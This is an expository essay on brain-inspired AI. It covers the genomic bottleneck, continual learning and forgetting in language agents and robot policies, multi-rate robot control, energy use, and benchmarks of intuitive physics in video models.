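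A simple sum shows how little a genome can record. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. Picking out one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a full wiring list would need

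$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}, \qquad \frac{3.7 \times 10^{15}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 600{,}000$$

times the capacity of the genome, even if every letter did nothing but describe the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. A complete table of connections among its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million. Larger animals have to inherit rules for growing a brain. A rule can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size.

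Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps. A short description can't include details specific to one generation's surroundings, so it has to keep what is useful in general. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so evolution could have given us a longer one, and Zador takes this as a hint that the limit may be an advantage. This is weak support, because genome size changes for many reasons unrelated to the brain, and the idea still needed an experimental test.

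### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) used two artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A large network performs the task, and a small "genomic" network generates the large one's connections. Each neuron in the large network has a label, which in the simplest case is a string of ten binary digits. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair builds the large network. This loosely imitates how growing nerve fibres use molecules on other cells to find their partners.

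Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The large network trains briefly on the task.
2. The genomic network learns to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as it can.
3. The genomic network's output replaces the connections of the large network, and the cycle starts again.

Formally, the aim is to find the genome $G$ that minimises

$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G),$$

where $E_0$ is the error of the large network before it has had any training of its own, $H$ is the size of the genome, and $\gamma$ sets the price of size. In practice the researchers fixed the size and minimised the error.

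| Task | Compression | Accuracy with no further training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on both tasks. With 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so the result depended on the particular wiring. In the video game BeamRider, a network started at nearly its full trained score even after roughly 3,500-fold compression.

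In one experiment, a simulated cheetah earned rewards for running forwards. With ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as sliding on its chin or back. Networks compressed through a genome, though only 4.9-fold, ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers then raised gravity by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster. Compression had apparently removed tricks that worked only under the original conditions.

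The compressed networks started ahead of networks that began from random connections but then improved at the same rate, although Zador had suggested in 2019 that innate structure would let machines learn quickly. A genome evolved on handwritten digits also made it slightly harder for a network to learn to recognise clothes. Transfer between photographs and house numbers worked, and it matched a copy of the entire trained network with 92 times fewer numbers. It beat the copy only when the researchers transferred just the earliest layers. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that innate structure gives good performance at birth than that it speeds up later learning.

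A later study, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), applied the method to a recurrent network that gained modules as it took on harder versions of a task. The connections produced by ordinary training became markedly more complex in the newest modules, while those the method generated stayed simple. Zador told Middlebrooks that he had hoped to ignore the biology of development, but now wants to grow networks by applying a few simple rules repeatedly, as an embryo grows from a single cell. Any such scheme favours some circuits over others, and he thinks only experiments can show which of these biases are right.

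### Whether pretraining already does evolution's job

Engineers can reply that pretraining plays the role of evolution, after which a foundation model may need only a few examples of a new task, much as a colt needs only a few hours to walk. Zador anticipated this argument, writing that training an artificial network combines evolution and lifetime learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it. It is therefore unfair to compare the trillions of words used to train a language model with the tens of millions a child hears in its first few years, because the child also starts with the results of 500 million years of selection.

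However, a pretrained model provides a much larger inheritance than a genome does. Anyone who adapts one starts with all or most of its weights. A model with 9 billion weights, small by 2026 standards, takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, 24 times as much as the human genome. Pretraining therefore never has to discard incidental detail. The data also differ, because natural selection depended on the results of animals' own actions, while models mostly pretrain on data that their own actions didn't produce.

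Pretraining seems to supply most of the innate structure that Zador argued for in 2019. The house-number experiment suggests that copying all the weights usually works as well as copying a compressed version. The case for adding a bottleneck rests on results like the simulated cheetah's, which come from small networks and a simple body. But movement is where animals inherit the most and text-trained models the least, so robotics is the most promising place to test the bottleneck at scale.

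### Fast and slow memory

A colt that can walk goes on to learn its way around its own field, whereas most foundation models stop learning when their training ends. Zador and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that learns nothing from an unusual junction with a doctor who improves with every patient.

Engineers freeze the weights so that new training doesn't erase old skills. Suppose a household robot has learned to hold a porcelain cup lightly, and then trains for a week on lifting iron pans. Each update adjusts the weights to grip harder. The same weights help to set the grip for cups, and nothing in the pan data shows the damage, so the robot may crush the next cup it picks up. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Keeping the weights nearly fixed would protect old skills but prevent the robot from learning new ones.

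Complementary learning systems theory explains how brains may avoid the dilemma by keeping two stores. The hippocampus records an episode after one or a few exposures. Only a small set of its neurons fires for each episode, so even similar episodes overlap little and do not overwrite each other. The neocortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent episodes and the neocortex absorbs them. Sleep also helps the brain forget what is probably useless. A robot built this way would immediately store that a particular cup cracked on Tuesday, and would learn over the following months that thin porcelain cracks.

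Chemical signals help determine when and how much the brain learns. Dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal received and the reward it expected, and this signal controls how readily connections change in the striatum and prefrontal cortex. Noradrenaline signals novelty and shifts an animal from relying on what it knows towards exploring. Acetylcholine affects when connections change. Engineers, by contrast, usually choose a schedule of learning rates before training starts, so the rate does not rise when something notable happens, such as a cup breaking.

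Zador and colleagues regard the usual engineering responses as workarounds. In their view, a longer context, the text a model can consider at once, is still a fixed buffer that empties between sessions. Retrieval, which searches a document store and adds the results to the context, leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, damages older knowledge. Rao and colleagues likewise propose building episodic memory into the architecture of foundation models.

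### Learning without changing the weights

The workarounds have improved. Many AI agents now save notes and reusable procedures between sessions, so they lose less of what they learn. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe the field's general move from changing a model's weights to changing the memory, skill libraries and rules around it.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from such experience. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. An agent that works out the naming scheme early needs fewer searches later, until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of its knowledge wrong. The researchers ran each system both with its accumulated experience and without it, and calculated

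$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. The gain is thus the share of the available improvement that experience delivered.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context and no special memory, achieved 25.4%. The same model with a notepad that it edited itself reached 18.2%, and a system that maintained a playbook of lessons reached 8.6% at the highest cost. Agents often held on to early mistakes after feedback had exposed them. Stronger models have come out since, but the ranking is a reason not to assume that a purpose-built memory will beat a simple record of what happened.

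*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, tested newer models. Professionals in 12 fields wrote its 120 jobs. Each job has five levels, with later levels building on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in the coding tool Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the jobs. These scores reflect both learning and general skill, since a stronger model would pass more levels even if it remembered nothing.

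There are also commercial reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. As *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out, a released model accumulates test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals that all refer to one exact set of weights, so an update invalidates them. A memory store outside the model avoids this and, unlike a hippocampus, can be shared. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), memories that one model had built up while working also helped other models.

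### Writing experience into the weights

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One such fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked new questions about the first nineteen facts. The model answered 1% correctly when each fact had been repeated in the same words, and 46% when each had been presented through 24 varied examples, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. The original model, without this training, scored 91% when the fact was in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

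Whether the model retained an old fact depended much more on how it learned later facts than on how it had learned the old one. After ten later facts taught with varied examples, the model answered 44 to 48% of questions about the original fact correctly, against 8 to 9% after ten taught with repeated statements. Many forgotten facts also left traces. Among facts that the model could no longer use at all after repeated-statement training, the typical one kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to its statement, so part of the forgetting was a loss of access.

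Researchers have several older defences against forgetting. Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks with the new data, and is the closest counterpart to what the hippocampus does in sleep. Other methods give each task its own part of the network. A third approach protects the weights that mattered most before. Its best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*}\right)^2,$$

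where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how important that weight was, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The robot that learned about pans would pay a penalty for moving the weights on which its cup grip depended most.

Newer systems combine these ideas with learning during deployment. *CLaaS* (2026) updates a deployed agent's weights while replaying stored episodes from the agent's own work. *Nested Learning* (2025) presents a language model, Hope, whose memory has several levels that update at different speeds.

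Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared updating an agent's weights with keeping its past attempts in the context. They tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing faults in one piece of software or measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best results were 37.0% with weight updates alone, 49.4% with past attempts in the context, and 51.6% with both.

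The 2.2-point margin for combining them is small relative to standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, but reinforcement learning on the weights helped under all four ways of managing the context, by up to 6.3 points. The agents' behaviour is more informative than the scores. With past attempts in context, they stopped looking up things they had already seen, but they also skipped checks that each new task needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted a repair without first running a query. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking while still avoiding the repeated lookups.

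It seems useful for the context to hold facts about a place and the weights to hold habits. This only partly resembles the brain's arrangement, because each attempt updated both directly and no memories moved from the context, the fast store, to the weights, the slow one. The workshop paper's claim that AI cannot learn after deployment is too strong, since the context alone raised success by 20 points, but its underlying point about consolidation is sounder.

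### Robots that forget in unfamiliar scenes

Robots may need to change their weights more than software agents do, because a physical skill such as a grip is hard to record in written notes. Much of the research uses vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026) reported that these models retain old tasks far better than expected as they learn new ones.

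Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found in November that this resistance can be superficial. They trained such a policy, Pi0, on one simulated task after another, replaying 1,000 stored frames per task. In familiar scenes, success on old tasks hardly changed. The team then altered the lighting, camera angle, object layout, robot's starting position and other details. The policy had already done worse in these altered scenes just after learning each task, and later training reduced its success there by a further 16 to 48 percentage points on average, often to nearly zero.

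The stored frames came only from the familiar scenes, and Ruiz and colleagues had suspected that rehearsing them would narrow what the policy knew. Information about the robot's hand and the object survived inside the network, but a simple decoder trained on familiar scenes could not read it. This resembles the traces of forgotten facts in O'Neill's language models. Both studies suggest that variety in the training data protects old knowledge better than repetition does. A sleeping brain that replayed each episode identically would presumably have the same problem.

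What a robot replays also matters, because plain replay samples few frames from short but critical moments, such as when the fingers close. *PHASER* (2026) samples these moments more often, and improved average success by up to 31% over plain replay with the same budget. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) had a robot policy ask for help where it was uncertain, then trained it on human demonstrations of how to recover. Training on the recoveries alone caused catastrophic forgetting, while replay and elastic weight consolidation both traded off learning the recoveries against keeping old skills.

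### A reflex that recalibrates itself

The brain also protects old skills by keeping them in separate layers. A person who shakes their head while reading can still make out the words, because the vestibulo-ocular reflex turns their eyes the opposite way at almost the same speed. Balance organs in the inner ear sense the rotation, and a short chain of neurons passes the signal to the eye muscles in about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part.

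Let $\dot h$ be the speed at which the head turns and $g$ the gain of the reflex, so that the eyes turn back at speed $g\dot h$. Without glasses, a gain of about 1 keeps the image still. Now suppose the person puts on new glasses that magnify by a factor $m$. The scene seems to move faster when the head turns, and the image slips across the retina at speed

$$s = (m - g)\,\dot h.$$

With a magnification of 1.1 and a head turning at 100 degrees a second, the slip is 10 degrees a second, which is enough to blur print. The cerebellum detects the slip and slowly corrects the gain. In a simplified form, each head turn changes it by

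$$\Delta g = \eta\, s\, \dot h,$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. The gain rises while the eyes move too little, falls while they move too much, and settles when $g = m$. This takes hours to days. The new gain then passes to the vestibular nucleus, a relay in the fast pathway, which leaves the cerebellum free for the next correction.

Information about the slip arrives too late to help during the head turn that caused it, but it can improve the response to the next one. Slow learning thus improves the reflex without delaying it. Zador and colleagues see the same pattern throughout the control of movement. The spinal cord produces reflexes within milliseconds, the cerebellum adjusts movements over seconds to minutes, the basal ganglia choose among competing plans, and the cortex plans further ahead. Because the spinal cord pulls a hand away from heat and corrects posture, the cortex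 can plan without attending to either.

### Robots that run at several speeds

Robot builders have arrived at a similar arrangement for practical reasons. Figure AI's *Helix* explains that models for understanding images and language are general but slow, while policies that turn camera images into movements are fast but narrow, so the company paired the two. In the first Helix, from February 2025, a planning model of about 7 billion weights runs at 7 to 9 hertz (updates per second), according to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. It passes a summary of the scene and the goal to an 80-million-weight policy that moves the robot's upper body at 200 hertz. *The 2026 Standard Stack* describes the same division in GO-2, from the Chinese company AgiBot, and in NVIDIA's GR00T N1, which has 1.34 billion weights for planning and 900 million for movement.

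*Introducing Helix 02* describes a third layer that Figure AI added to handle balance and contact at 1,000 hertz. The rates matter because a controller cannot respond between updates. If the fragile cup slips from the hand just after one update, it has fallen $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.8 \times t^2$ metres by the next, where $t$ is the time between updates in seconds.

| Controller | Updates per second | Time between updates | Fall of a dropped cup in that time |
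|---|---|---|---|
| Helix planner | about 8 | 125 ms | 7.7 cm |
| TurboVLA, a single model | 32 | 31 ms | 4.8 mm |
| Helix fast policy | 200 | 5 ms | 0.12 mm |
| Helix 02 balance and contact layer | 1,000 | 1 ms | 0.005 mm |

These are minimum figures, since sensing, computing and moving the fingers all add delay. *TurboVLA* (2026) takes the opposite approach, making one vision-language-action model fast enough to work without a separate planner. It runs at 32 hertz on a single consumer graphics card and succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 simulated trials on a standard set of tasks. Some of the layering in today's robots may therefore compensate for slow models and become unnecessary as models get faster. This is less likely for the layers that control balance and contact, where an error of a few millimetres can break the cup.

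Figure's Helix 02 also departs from the workshop's advice. Zador and colleagues recommend using control theory, with formal guarantees of safety, for the lowest layers and learning for the higher ones. *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, published by The Decoder, reports that Helix 02's lowest layer is a neural network of 10 million weights, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and coordination. The network trained in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. Animal reflexes also lack formal guarantees, but they have been tested for much longer. In the company's video, the robot closes a drawer with its hip and lifts a dishwasher door with its foot. Figure published no error rates and did not say how many attempts the video took, so it is easier to judge how smoothly the robot moves than how safe it is.

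Helix 02 has layers like an animal's, but its lowest one learned its skills in advance. In the eye reflex, a slow part of the brain keeps correcting a fast part and then transfers the correction to it. An equivalent robot would detect over some days that a worn joint made its hand stop two centimetres short, and would adjust the fast layer until the planner no longer had to compensate. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) does part of this by having a robot policy with frozen weights store its successful attempts and use them to guide later ones in similar situations. But the correction stays in a separate memory instead of becoming part of the fast controller.

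### The energy bill

A robot that learned all day would also use energy all day. Zador and colleagues put the brain's power at about 20 watts and the electricity for training a frontier language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. Over the first twenty years of life, a brain uses

$$20\ \text{W} \times 20\ \text{years} \times 8{,}766\ \text{hours per year} \approx 3.5\ \text{MWh},$$

so training the model takes as much energy as about 14,000 people's brains use while growing up.

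The comparison is loose, and most of the problems with it make the model look less efficient than it is. One training run serves many people, so if 100 million people use the model, each person's share of the training electricity is half a kilowatt-hour, about what a brain uses in a day. That share excludes the electricity used to answer their questions, whereas the brain's 3.5 megawatt-hours cover both learning and use.

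The figure for the brain also leaves out the energy used during evolution, which served as pretraining. Zador's 2019 paper refers to quadrillions of individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that $10^{15}$ ancestors each ran a nervous system on a thousandth of a watt for one year. They would have used nearly 9 million gigawatt-hours, or about 175,000 times the energy used by the training run. Billions of people now share what evolution produced, just as millions of users share a model.

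The brain uses very little energy for what it does, and Zador and colleagues attribute this to its design. Ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. In the brain, synapses and neurons store and process information in the same place. A transformer also computes with billions of weights at every step, whatever the input, while only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment.

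Event-driven chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 copy this principle with artificial neurons that compute only when a signal arrives. Event cameras similarly report changes in brightness at each point instead of sending complete pictures. The chips save a lot of energy when few neurons are active, but today's large models keep most of their neurons active. Zador and colleagues therefore think the hardware needs algorithms designed for it from the start, because removing connections from a finished dense model is not enough.

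Energy matters more to a robot than to a data centre because a robot has to carry its own supply. TurboVLA runs on an RTX 4090, a graphics card that can draw 450 watts, more than twenty times the power a brain uses. The model needs less than a gigabyte of memory, so a smaller chip could probably run it, though perhaps at fewer than 32 updates a second.

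## What video models learn about the physical world

In their 2026 programme, Zador and colleagues propose training machines in the order in which infants seem to learn, starting with watching. Engineers already do this first step on a very large scale with video foundation models, which learn mainly from video, usually by predicting hidden or future parts of it.

Video records movement and contact in the order they happen, so a model can learn from it what usually follows what. A clip of a woman putting down a cup of tea shows her hand slow as it nears the table, the cup stop at the surface, and the tea keep rocking for a moment. The sentence "She put the cup down" leaves out these details. Video is also closer than text to what animals take in, since any animal with eyes sees a changing picture. The clips don't need labels, because the recording already contains what the model must predict.

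Video is also plentiful. Meta trained the model in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) on more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube. A child awake for twelve hours a day would need over 200 years to see as much. The same team later used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to plan the movements of a robot arm.

### Two ways to train on video

Most video generators, the programs that turn a description or a picture into a clip, learn by diffusion. Training takes a clip $x$, usually compressed into a smaller array of numbers, and random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size. It mixes the two at a noise level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1:

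$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x + \sigma\,\epsilon.$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the noise level and a condition $c$, such as a text description or the clip's first frame. In one common version of the method, it learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the clip by minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many clips, noise samples and noise levels. To make a new clip, the generator starts from pure noise, at $\sigma = 1$, and uses these estimates to remove the noise in small steps until $\sigma$ reaches 0.

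This loss is a sum over every part of the picture. If the fragile cup fills 1% of the frame, it accounts for about 1% of the terms, and the leaves outside the window may account for far more. The generator has to place each leaf, even though its position can't be predicted.

V-JEPA 2 uses the other method, which predicts hidden parts of a video in an abstract feature space. An encoder $E_\theta$ turns each small patch of a clip, 16 by 16 pixels over two frames, into a vector of features. Training hides large blocks of the clip $y$, leaving a partial clip $x$, and a second network, the predictor $P_\phi$, estimates the feature vectors of the hidden patches:

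$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y}\ \big\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\big\rVert_1.$$

$\Delta_y$ marks where the hidden patches were, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. If the encoder gave every patch the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the targets come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slow-moving average of the first copy's. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, keeps training from adjusting the targets directly to make them easier to predict.

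The encoder can then leave out unpredictable details. In Assran and colleagues' example of a field, a pixel-based model must predict the position of each blade of grass, while theirs can concentrate on the path of a moving object. The disadvantages are that people cannot watch the model's predictions, and that the encoder may leave out a detail that is hard to predict but important, such as a hairline crack in a cup.

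In practice the encoder discards less than this description suggests. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained simple classifiers on V-JEPA 2's features to tell which of four appearances a clip had, such as its original colours or shifted ones. The classifiers were right 97.7% of the time, slightly more often than classifiers trained on the features of VideoMAE2, a model that fills in hidden pixels. However, V-JEPA 2's features are less sensitive to colour in its last layer than in its first. In the first layer, a shift in hue moved a clip's features by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos. In the last layer, it moved them by only 8% of that distance.

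V-JEPA 2's features are useful for recognising and anticipating actions. With the encoder frozen, a small classifier named the right action in 77.3% of clips of people doing things to objects, such as throwing or uncovering them. Another classifier predicted a cook's next action, and its five best guesses included the right one about 40% of the time, a 44% improvement on the previous best model. Increasing the training data alone, from 2 million to 22 million videos, raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by only one percentage point.

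### Tests of surprise

Recognising that someone is throwing a ball doesn't require much physics, so researchers borrowed a method from developmental psychology to test whether a model has learned that balls do not vanish. Babies cannot explain what they expect, so psychologists show them a possible event and a matching impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible event.

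Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave the same kind of test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model encodes the first few frames of a clip and predicts the features of the frames that follow. Its "surprise" is the average difference $E$ between the predicted features and the actual ones. It gets a pair of clips right if

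$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}} > 0,$$

so a model that guesses would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% on two other sets. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks, as did two chatbots that accept video and were asked which clip was impossible. V-JEPA did best on rules about single objects, such as that they keep their shape and still exist when hidden. In one set it scored 98.1% on whether an object had proper support, against 58.4% for untrained networks. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

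These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the number of frames each model saw beforehand to suit each test. They concluded that a general learning method can acquire intuitive physics without the knowledge of objects that some psychologists think infants are born with. A version trained on only 128 hours of different footage still scored above 70% on every IntPhys rule it was tested on. But every training run processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this version went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times. The result shows that built-in knowledge of objects is not necessary, but it is weak evidence about how a colt or a baby comes to understand physics, since neither has time for 2,000 repetitions.

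The 98% score did not carry over to harder scenes. IntPhys 2 has moving cameras, realistic shadows and objects that naturally block one another. People score 96.44% on it. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA 2, trained on a million hours of video, scored 52%.

A clue to what had gone wrong comes from a scene that Hristov and colleagues rendered in 256 versions. A ball drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling.

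| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for the stopping ball in both settings, which is correct over the opening, where the ball should fall, but wrong over the platform, where it should stop. Presumably a ball that keeps falling is easier to predict than one that stops, whatever is underneath it. When the researchers set a single error threshold for impossible events and applied it to new scenes, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips.

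Prediction error had other odd properties. For a smaller version of V-JEPA 2, clips that repeated a single frame produced more error on average than the original videos, even though nothing happens in them. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. The features did contain some information about physics, since a classifier trained on them could tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAE2's features. So predicting features seems to teach a model a little more physics than predicting pixels, but prediction error is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

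### What infants and pets see

Perhaps the models were trained on the wrong videos, since YouTube is not much like an infant's experience. Garrido and colleagues suggested training on footage of what infants see, and Su and colleagues did so with SAYCam. It contains 472 hours of video from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. At twelve waking hours a day, that is less than six weeks of one child's life.

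Earlier work had shown that general-purpose networks can learn useful representations of objects from the children's footage in SAYCam. But a V-JEPA model trained on it scored 50% on the physics benchmark IntPhys 2, exactly chance. A model trained to fill in hidden pixels of the same footage scored 53%, and one trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. These scores are all so close to chance that their ranking means little. Training on the children's footage neither helped nor hurt compared with training on a million hours of internet video.

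In November 2026, Xu and Cai reported in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* on a V-JEPA model trained on BabyView, a newer collection of about 868 hours of video from children aged 6 to 36 months. The usual measure of surprise averages the error over the whole picture, although the impossible event may occupy one corner of it for half a second. So they marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the error there as well.

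The two measures often disagreed. At an early stage of training, both were right on 47 of 150 pairs of clips and both were wrong on 60. Only the local measure was right on 24 pairs, and only the whole-picture measure was right on 19. In those 19, the model got credit for an error somewhere other than the impossible event. Each measure was right less than half the time. With further training, the model responded more strongly at the site of the violation, but its accuracy improved only modestly. When Xu and Cai counted only the relevant part of the picture, the accuracy of an older model trained on SAYCam fell from about 80% to 54% on one rule, that objects move along continuous paths.

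EgoPet, a dataset that Amir Bar and colleagues published in 2024, contains about 84 hours of video from cameras worn by animals, mostly dogs and cats. The footage shows both the wearer's own movement and its encounters with other animals and people, which other datasets tend to keep apart. Pretraining on EgoPet helped more with a task taken from a walking four-legged robot than pretraining on earlier datasets did. That task is more modest than learning intuitive physics, and footage from dogs suits it well because the robot's camera is at about the same height and shakes in much the same way.

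None of this fairly reproduces infancy. Even BabyView covers only about ten weeks of waking time, drawn from many children, and a camera on a child's forehead does not record where the child is looking. Su and colleagues acknowledge that more such footage might help, but they think the missing ingredient is more likely the child's own movement. They point out that BabyView includes accelerometer readings, which record how the camera moved, but they trained no model on these readings, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

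### Physics tests for video generators

Generators face a harder test because they have to produce the event, not just react to it. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) cleaned up an earlier benchmark of 66 real experiments, such as falling dominoes and a tennis ball rolling into a rubber duck. Researchers ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A generator gets a description and either one frame or the first three seconds of video, then generates the next five seconds.

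The score compares the generated video with the first take of the experiment. Three measures concern overlap. They ask where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move, and each divides the area that two videos share by the area that they cover together. The fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. If $v$ is the generated video's result on a measure and $r$ is the result of the second real take, the score for one video is

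$$s = \tfrac14\left[\min\!\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{pixel}}}{v_{\text{pixel}}}\right) + \sum_{m=1}^{3} \min\!\left(1, \frac{v_m}{r_m}\right)\right].$$

The pixel term is inverted because a smaller difference is better. The benchmark multiplies the average by 100, so a score of 100 means the generated videos resemble the first take as closely as a repeat of the real experiment does.

The best of six generators, xAI's Grok Imagine Video, scored 34.8 in the June 2026 paper. It scored 52.7 for where things moved but 21.4 for where and when they moved, so much of its error was in the timing. A single run of OpenAI's Sora 2 had scored 40.6 in October 2025, but by April 2026 the same prompts averaged 15.7 with what was nominally the same model. Rädsch and colleagues do not explain the fall, but a company can change the model behind its web service without changing the name.

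The newest scores, from November, are in *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). MiniMax H3 scored 36.42 when it started from one image and 42.88 when it started from three seconds of video. Another generator, LTX-2.5, scored 44.67 from three seconds of video. The 36.42 is hardly evidence of progress since June, because both teams tested HunyuanVideo 1.5 and got different scores, 33.4 and 31.17.

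Liu and colleagues also examined the failures in 100 videos from each of two generators. In most failures, an expected event never happened or happened differently. In one clip, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel went back onto the table. They therefore added GPT-6 Astra, which can read images, as a planner. It decides what should happen next, the generator makes a short clip of that, and a program checks whether it happened. If it did not, the generator tries again. This raised MiniMax H3's score to 38.41 when given an image and 47.40 when given video, without further training. Part of the missing knowledge of what happens next was thus available in a model trained largely on text.

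The two training methods can also work together. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes generating several candidate videos and using a feature-predicting model to favour the more plausible ones. It reports 62.0% on the original version of Physics-IQ, which is not comparable with the scores above. Liu and colleagues measured a gain of 0.2 to 1.6 points from the same technique with MiniMax H3 on the Verified version.

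Comparing a generated video with one recording penalises a video that shows a different but equally possible outcome. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by putting two objects in the same scene. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together, whatever the size of the blocks or the speed of the film. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the quantities that ought to be equal, here the two arrival times, the score is

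$$1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}.$$

Arrival times of 1 second and 1.5 seconds would score 0.8. Across eight kinds of experiment, from pendulums to bouncing balls, the best of six generators, Wan2.2, averaged 0.419. Google's Gemini Omni Flash averaged 0.409 and Veo 3.1 averaged 0.379. All six scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Omni scored 0.852 on the sliding blocks, so the weakness varies by experiment.

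Other benchmarks show the same gap between visual quality and physics. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects, 0.75 for the right actions and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. *PVBench* (2026) covers newer generators, including MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5, and reports that they score low on collisions, forces and changes of energy. Some generators that lead on visual quality rank lower on physics.

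### Turning generated videos into robot actions

A person watching a generated video may overlook a cup that slides a little too far, but a robot that copies the video will fail to get the cup. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, January 2026) introduced WoW-World-Eval, a benchmark that includes the stricter test of whether a robot can succeed by copying the video. The paper calls the benchmark an embodied Turing test, but it evaluates videos of a robot arm, whereas the test in the white paper evaluates the behaviour of an artificial animal.

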